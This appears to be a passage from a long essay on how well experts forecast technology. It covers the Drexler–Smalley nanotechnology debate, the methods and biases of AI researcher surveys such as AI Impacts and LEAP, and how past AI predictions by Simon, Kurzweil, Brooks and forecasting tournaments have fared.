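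Smalley ended by arguing that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, just as pushing two people together does not make them fall in love. When two molecules react, many atoms have to move together along a particular path. He wrote that a robot arm would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably. He took Drexler's failure to offer a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly agreed.

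Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Ribosomes build proteins without them, and his technical work had never relied on them, although his loose language had helped cause the misunderstanding. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents with almost no water.

But Smalley's point about the short list of reactions was good, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's proposal. Even if that was true, an argument can survive criticism for years because nobody has tested it. A lay reader could know that Smalley had attacked something Drexler did not propose and still not know whether Drexler's own proposal would work.

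A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the question in *A Matter of Size* in 2006 and did not side with either man. It accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such manufacturing systems, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions they could carry out, how fast they would run, how many errors they would make or the best way to develop them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments that connected with the theory.

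Few such experiments followed. Supporters of Drexler's ideas simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations the tool failed four times out of five, usually because the atoms came away with it, much as Smalley's sticky fingers objection would suggest. In a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time. In 2008 a group under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham began attempting this kind of chemistry on real diamond. After ten months they had only a few blurred images of the surface, so they switched to silicon, where they rearranged atoms by mechanical force. In 2023 Moriarty said that nobody had yet used such a probe to build even a simple three-dimensional structure.

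Smalley has so far been right about how hard the chemistry would be, but nobody has shown that assemblers are impossible. Two decades without an assembler would be stronger evidence against Drexler if many well-funded groups had tried to build one. By contrast, companies spend enormous sums on strong AI, and the systems can do more each year, so when someone objects that a method will not work, researchers usually test the objection experimentally within a few years.

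### Why famous cases prove little

Newcomb's and Rutherford's verdicts are famous because they were wrong about something important. People have little reason to remember an expert dismissing an idea that later failed. A list of famous mistakes therefore cannot show how often experts are wrong.

An invented example makes this clearer. Suppose that inventors propose 1,000 technologies, of which 100 eventually succeed. Experts dismiss 90% of the ideas that will fail and 30% of those that will succeed:

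| | Experts dismiss it | Experts do not dismiss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Fails | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

A technology that the experts dismiss has a 30 in 840 (3.6%) chance of success, while one they do not dismiss has a 70 in 160 (44%) chance, so these experts are well worth listening to. Their 30 wrong dismissals would still provide enough embarrassing quotations for a book, and few of its readers would ever hear about the 810 correct dismissals. Experts with no insight, who dismissed ideas at random, would fill a similar book.

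In this example, a dismissal should divide someone's estimate of the odds of success by three. Someone who thought a technology had a 10% chance should lower that to 3.6%, but someone with good independent reasons to think the chance was 50% should lower it only to 25%. Even a 3.6% chance may matter a great deal if the technology would be as important as nuclear weapons.

The same selective memory makes enthusiasts look less accurate than they were. People remember the repeated predictions that fusion power was twenty years away, and forget the engineers who correctly said that a bridge or a new chip would take three years. Measuring how accurately experts forecast requires choosing a set of forecasts before looking at the results and then scoring all of them.

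### Studies that scored whole sets of forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included home computers and pocket telephones, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the predictions to have come true on time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

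If "very likely" meant 90% and half of the predictions came true, Kahn and Wiener's average Brier score was about 0.41 (half of 0.01 plus half of 0.81), worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. In computing, where 80% of the predictions came true, the score improves to 0.17. Albright attributed this to the steady trends computing already had in 1967, falling costs and rising performance, which a forecaster could extend.

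*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared forecasting methods and found that expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that actually happened, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate about timing. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early, which counts against the popular idea that technologists are always too optimistic.

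Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high, even though the forecasts looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than forecasts about weapons and other technologies with physical effects. This fits Albright's result, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were unusually accurate. Forecasts of AI may not have been as accurate, because a computer's speed is far easier to extrapolate than its intelligence.

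These three studies mostly scored predictions that something would happen, not verdicts that something was impossible. So they show that experts often expect too much or get the date wrong, but they don't provide real figures to replace the invented 90% and 30%. Scoring old forecasts also takes some judgment, because many are so vague that a generous reader could count them as correct.

Judging cost forecasts takes less interpretation. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from two simple models. One model assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The other, known as Wright's law, assumes that it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20 percent, a $100 solar panel would cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. The researchers gave the models only data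 from before each forecast date, so their forecasts could not benefit from hindsight.

The models' ranges contained the true 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer to it. The experts were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think that government policies and market changes sped up progress in ways that neither the experts nor past trends captured.

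## What AI researchers answer when surveyed

A survey is better evidence of what a whole field thinks than famous quotations from a few eminent people, because the organisers choose whom to ask before they know the answers. Newspapers often reduce a survey of AI researchers to a single year, such as 2042 for machines that can do every task better than people. That year depends on several decisions the organisers make after sending the invitations, some of which change it by decades.

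The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts. Her team has asked almost the same questions in four rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each. The dates below, from Grace and colleagues and, for the last round, Portfolio, are the years by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and of full automation of labour:

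| Round | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old.

Researchers forecast in 2016 that HLMI was 45 years away, and in 2024 that it was 18 years away. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time between the forecasts, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. Readers can easily mistake the whole drop for a change in opinion. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the wait had shortened by about eight years since 2016, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. Nearly all of the change in opinion came after 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

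### Who counts as an expert

Grace's team invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. Respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the wider invitation does not explain why the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

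Choosing respondents by their publications is transparent and stops organisers from picking people whose views they like. But it misses many researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Portfolio reports that the organisers think these researchers are probably under-represented. This may make the forecast date too late, since Field and colleagues found company researchers less sceptical of explosive AI progress than academics.

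An older survey suggests that the choice of experts matters less than one might expect. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013 (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016). The median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among people at AGI conferences, 2048 among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among members of the Greek AI association and among the hundred most-cited AI authors. People who attend AGI conferences presumably take the idea seriously, yet their median was only ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. Forecasts varied far more within each group, with standard deviations of more than a century.

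Müller and Bostrom's survey had an overall median of 2040, and AI Impacts' survey three years later had 2061. Müller and Bostrom used an easier definition of HLMI, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean researchers had become more pessimistic. Their definition required a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts' requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even specialists mix up the two definitions. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attaches the easier one to AI Impacts' results.

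### Who replies

For the 2024 round, the team sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The response rate had been 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that response rates like these are normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys in which the expected rate was about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

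A survey with a normal response rate can still be misleading. Suppose that 15% of researchers reply, and half of them expect HLMI within 25 years. The true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if everyone who ignored the invitation disagrees, to 92.5%, if they all agree. The survey is informative only if people's opinions have little effect on whether they reply.

Grace's team tries to get a representative sample by describing the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", paying respondents $50 and sending many reminders. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when they saw what the survey was about. The team also looked up details of people who had not replied, and found that women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely, and they tended to expect high-level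 machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts and alarmists cannot have dominated the sample. But most of the predicted dates therefore came from people who had not studied the question much before taking the fifteen-minute survey.

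### Tasks or occupations

The team randomly assigned respondents to answer about either HLMI or full automation of labour. The two milestones are close in meaning, but their predicted dates have always been more than 50 years apart.

Small differences between the questionnaires may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate may well choose a later date for all jobs. Also, only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

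Taken literally, the two dates imply that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people for decades before they can do every job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected the world to have such machines and do little with them for several generations. Probably very few do. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

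In the 2023 survey, researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the HLMI answers than to those for full automation. But a single research area should reach human level before machines can do everything, so this only weakly supports the earlier HLMI date.

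### Years or probabilities

The team also asks for dates in two ways. Half of the respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The others give its probability within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. A researcher's forecast should not depend on which version of the question they see, but it does. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers from 2023:

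| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Researchers asked to name a year thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing after 20 years. Those asked for a probability put the chance at only 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40. After the team processed the answers, the 50% date was 17 years away for one half of the sample and 34 years away for the other.

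The answers are also round numbers that look like rough guesses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round of the survey, gives median answers of 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation. The team gets a date as exact as 2136 only by combining many such guesses.

Wording can have a much larger effect on very small probabilities. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated the extinction risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Grace replies that she knows of only one study that found this effect, and that it is unclear which answers are more reliable. AI researchers may also be harder to influence, because they use probabilities in their work.

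### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gives only three points, for example 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 50. To estimate that person's answer for year 30, the team fits a curve that rises from 0% towards 100%. The curve comes from a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of the points exactly but usually misses the third.

Some of the fitted curves differ greatly from the respondents' answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting method counts this error as no worse than confusing 50% with 60%, because both are off by about ten percentage points. But the curve reduces the chance of it taking more than 150 years from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

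He then replaced them with curves that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, so this step matters much less than the wording of the questions.

### Combining the curves

Grace's team combines the forecasts by averaging the probabilities for each year, which limits the influence of any one person. Averaging the years does not work, because a few respondents typed in enormous numbers, making the mean wait for an even chance of full automation about 784,000 years.

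An average can still be far from what most people think. If five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95%, the mean is 33% but the median is 5%. The real answers were similarly split. For 2080 and 2100, many researchers' curves were close to 0% and many others were close to 100%, so very few of them held a view near the average.

Forecasting researchers sometimes recommend combining answers with the geometric mean of their odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. With the same change, the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. But many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer would set the result to that value regardless of the other answers. Adamczewski used the median, though he had very little confidence that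 it was better than the mean.

His more important change was to combine the answers about tasks and occupations, weighted equally. The table shows the years by which the 2023 forecasts reach each probability. His recalculation gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
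| Both, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski combined them because readers tend to remember one number, usually the earlier one. He checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the date for HLMI, and one also gave the date for full automation.

The 2073 date is harder to interpret. If the questions about occupations misled people, 2047 summarizes their views better. If the question about tasks made them forget surgeons and electricians, the later date from the occupation questions is better. An average is right only if both kinds of question are about equally misleading. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, so anyone who objects to combining should object to that too. This is fair, but it could equally be a reason to publish all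 four results.

The range of opinion is more informative than any of these dates. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance that all tasks or occupations could be automated by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The shaded band on AI Impacts' charts is much narrower because it shows only the uncertainty about the average. It shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before.

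### Criticism of the extinction question

Most of the criticism that Grace answers is about a different part of the survey, which asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In 2024 the median answer was 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objections to the framing of an earlier version.

Others suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace replies that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer in 2023 as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried people being overrepresented, but it is a poor answer to the complaint about framing, because people who have barely considered a subject are probably the easiest to influence by how a question is asked.

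Grace lists the forecasts' inconsistency among the survey's most serious weaknesses, and does not claim that the forecasts are reliable. She defends asking for them because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and because people used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about it. A survey can disprove that claim even if all its forecasts are poor.

### Surveys that ask something else

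A larger survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, drew more than 4,000 responses. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. More chose malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). This need not contradict Grace's survey, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. The 3% is also weak evidence of whether researchers think strong AI is possible, since someone who expects it soon may expect it to be safe. Grace adds that only 4% of the people invited took part, and that O'Donovan's team excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

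For its report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) brought together 24 experienced researchers to cover 17 topics and also surveyed the wider field. In that survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

Cybernews asked researchers a similar question in its October 2026 poll. About half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but 19.4% thought current methods were enough and another 26.2% thought they might be, according to Playtech. Researchers may have become more confident in current methods since early 2025, but the wording and samples differed too much to tell.

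### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

When a new round of a survey gives an earlier date, researchers may have changed their minds, or different people may have replied. One way to tell is to question the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that did this with some of AI Impacts' 2016 respondents, apparently for the first time in AI forecasting.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys, which compare the views of computer scientists, economists and other experts with those of the public. Superforecasters also take part. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters'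 from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Since these were the same people, a change in the sample cannot explain the rise.

In the 2026 wave, panelists also answered questions about AGI, which LEAP defines strictly as a commercially available system that outdoes nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work. They estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert put the probability at 80% and, assuming this would happen, the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80%, but the date at 2047.

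A headline that gives only the year 2050 omits the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Including it means multiplying the other probabilities by 0.8, which lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to 40% and the chance by 2065 from 75% to 60%. The date at which the experts' estimate reaches 50% is therefore in the late 2050s. This is approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

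LEAP's earlier results show how easily a summary can misstate a survey question. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. But the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

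An expert who gives 23% as the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" could put the chance of a majority choosing it anywhere from zero to nearly 46%. The chance is zero if the expert is certain that the share will be exactly 23%. But an expert who sees a 46% chance that just over half will choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody will would also give an expected share of about 23%. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because experts answer it with the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

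### How widely researchers accept the idea

Surveys are direct evidence of what researchers believe, and question wording affects their answers about whether strong AI is possible less than their answers about when it will arrive. Even in the least favourable version of AI Impacts' 2023 question, which asked for the probability of full automation within fixed periods, the median researcher gave a 10% chance within 50 years. In the Cybernews poll, only 3.9% said that AGI could not be built. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both thought AGI much more likely than not this century. These results contradict the claim that serious researchers regard strong AI as a fantasy, though they don't establish whether it can be built.

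The dates are evidence about the technology only if researchers have some ability to predict it. Averaging many guesses does not remove errors that everyone shares or that come from the question itself. A government deciding whether to prepare for the 2040s or the 2090s can find support for either in the 2024 survey, depending on whether it looks at the question about tasks or the one about occupations.

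## Whose forecasts about AI came true

Nobody can yet score the dates that researchers give for strong AI, but many other forecasts made about AI since the 1950s can now be checked. Optimists badly overestimated progress for the first few decades, while nearly everyone has underestimated it since late 2024.

### Simon, Minsky and their colleagues

*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints four predictions that Herbert Simon made for the next ten years, in a 1957 speech he wrote with Allen Newell. He predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics admired. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon based the predictions on a handful of early programs, and warned the audience that there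 were still very few successful examples. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, and the one about psychology still has not.

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work that a man can do. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their sources for Open Philanthropy, thinks that people exaggerate this one. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. But comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth automating, and a machine may also be able to do jobs that aren't. The context shows only that Simon was not predicting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has to be cheaper than human workers. His prediction that machines would be capable of all human work by 1980 was still wrong.

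Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he probably did not say this. He denied it, and the article contains obvious mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

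The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin improving themselves explosively in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date back sixteen years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

Simon and Minsky were the boldest forecasters in the early field, and less famous researchers were more cautious. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser's figures, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer, fifty years, was longer than in almost every survey since. The 59% who gave a date up to 2022 were wrong, but the rest may still be right.

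### A misread spreadsheet column

A popular claim is that AI experts predict AI no better than anyone else. Much of its support came from a 2012 paper by Armstrong and Sotala. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. It reported that experts contradicted one another, and that their predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions and old predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

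The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions. Its label "expert authority" covered experts who gave no reasons as well as non-experts who relied on experts. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were among five people who appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions:

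| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although the samples are very small. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found the same order in an edited version of the data, with AGI researchers the most optimistic and people outside AI and futurism the least. One would expect this if people who believe in AGI choose to work on it.

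The correction does not show that experts are more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. The data could show only who was more optimistic. The finding about failed predictions does not depend on the misread column. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people writing before and after 2000 thought AI was about equally far away, so the expected date had kept moving later.

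### Kurzweil, Brooks and Hinton

In the late 1990s, Kurzweil made 147 predictions about 2009. He scored them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and later told Fortune (2017) that 86% were correct. But *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that outside assessors judged only 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false.

His predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that volunteers rated 24% of them true or weakly true and about two-thirds false or weakly false. Many of the failed predictions involved virtual reality, such as one that phone calls would be so lifelike that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room.

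Some of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 comes from their vague wording. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that a charitable judge will call a vague prediction basically true when a stricter one will not. Kurzweil was the most charitable judge of his own predictions. Even so, a low average score on predictions about many gadgets is weak evidence about his most important forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. That forecast seemed fanciful in the 1990s but looks reasonable now. He reached it by extrapolating the growth of computing, which has been easier to predict than most technologies.

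Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, is the best-known sceptic whose forecasts have been scored. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions have held up well but were a little too optimistic, although many readers had thought them pessimistic.

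One of Brooks's successful predictions was that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas that researchers had already published. Large language models became that next big thing in 2023, and the paper behind them dates from 2017. Brooks admits he had no idea in advance that it would be language models. He was too optimistic about robots, and had hoped to see a laboratory demonstration by 2026 of one carrying a parcel from a van to inside a front door. There has been none.

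In most of his predictions, Brooks says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they count as correct even if it never happens. Anyone could build a good record by saying this about every proposed invention. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared several more of his predictions correct before their dates, leaving 19 open. He puts things that appear to have happened, but not in the way people promised, in a category called "hemming and hawing". It includes driverless taxis, because remote staff sometimes help the cars. The distinction is sensible, but it gives him a good deal of freedom in marking his own predictions.

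Brooks has spent fifty years in AI and robotics, and his record is a reason to trust him about machines that have to work in people's homes. It is a much weaker reason to trust him about software and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest. Gary Marcus says in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were right.

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known failed forecast overestimated AI. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* notes that radiologists were still in short supply in 2025 and used AI as an aid. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about what neural networks could learn, but the need for radiologists also depended on what else they do and how hospitals adopt new tools, and he had no special knowledge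 of either.

### The 2022 tournament

Individual records rarely allow a fair comparison, since each person chooses which questions to answer. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 put the same questions to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved. Domain experts here are people who specialised in the subject of the question:

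| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. The experts did better, but they still thought an olympiad gold medal by 2025 was very unlikely.

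Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, because the experts did worse on subjects other than AI. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate only on AI. Their advantage there may therefore come as much from a general faith in progress as from technical insight.

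Neither group's members beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend. The experts Tetlock studied had lost to similar rules decades earlier.

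### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. The website AI Digest asked for forecasts of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people replied between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard about the survey through social media or the site's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

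| Measure | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
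| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost exactly right, but some respondents answered after OpenAI announced in December that its o3 model had scored about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures. Without the announcement, the survey would have badly underestimated progress in mathematics as well.

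Outdated starting figures contributed to the two largest underestimates. The starting Cybench score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. Some respondents also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. The starting revenue figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the true total was around $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, so someone who started from the right number and expected it to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion.

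The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. Their median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The weapons result is debatable because OpenAI changed its rating system during the year, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected that question to have no clear answer.

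### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

The widest comparison so far, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers the 18 months to October 2026. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

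Several of the forecasts came from LEAP, the panel that questions the same people repeatedly. Most panelists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be 80% reliable at software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

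Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel did, but he still underestimated progress on benchmarks. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September. He was wrong partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a very hard benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a system can be improving quickly while its score is still low.

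Todd's rule is that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to eighteen months. If a six-month forecast is off by a factor of three, the result arrives a year late. With the same error, AGI promised in three years would take nine. In January 2026, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. That year ends in a few weeks, and companies still employ developers to direct the AI and check its work.

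This test is less systematic than the 2022 tournament. Todd chose the forecasts himself after seeing how events turned out, and company leaders rarely state probabilities or define their terms. He had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the results suit his earlier position. But he reports his own failures in detail, and the LEAP forecasts were on record before anyone knew the results.

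He counts *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, among the most accurate forecasts. It described AI companies automating their own research and soon afterwards building machines that surpass people at everything. By mid-2026 events had moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, so what it predicted would take 10 months took 11 to 14. It underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

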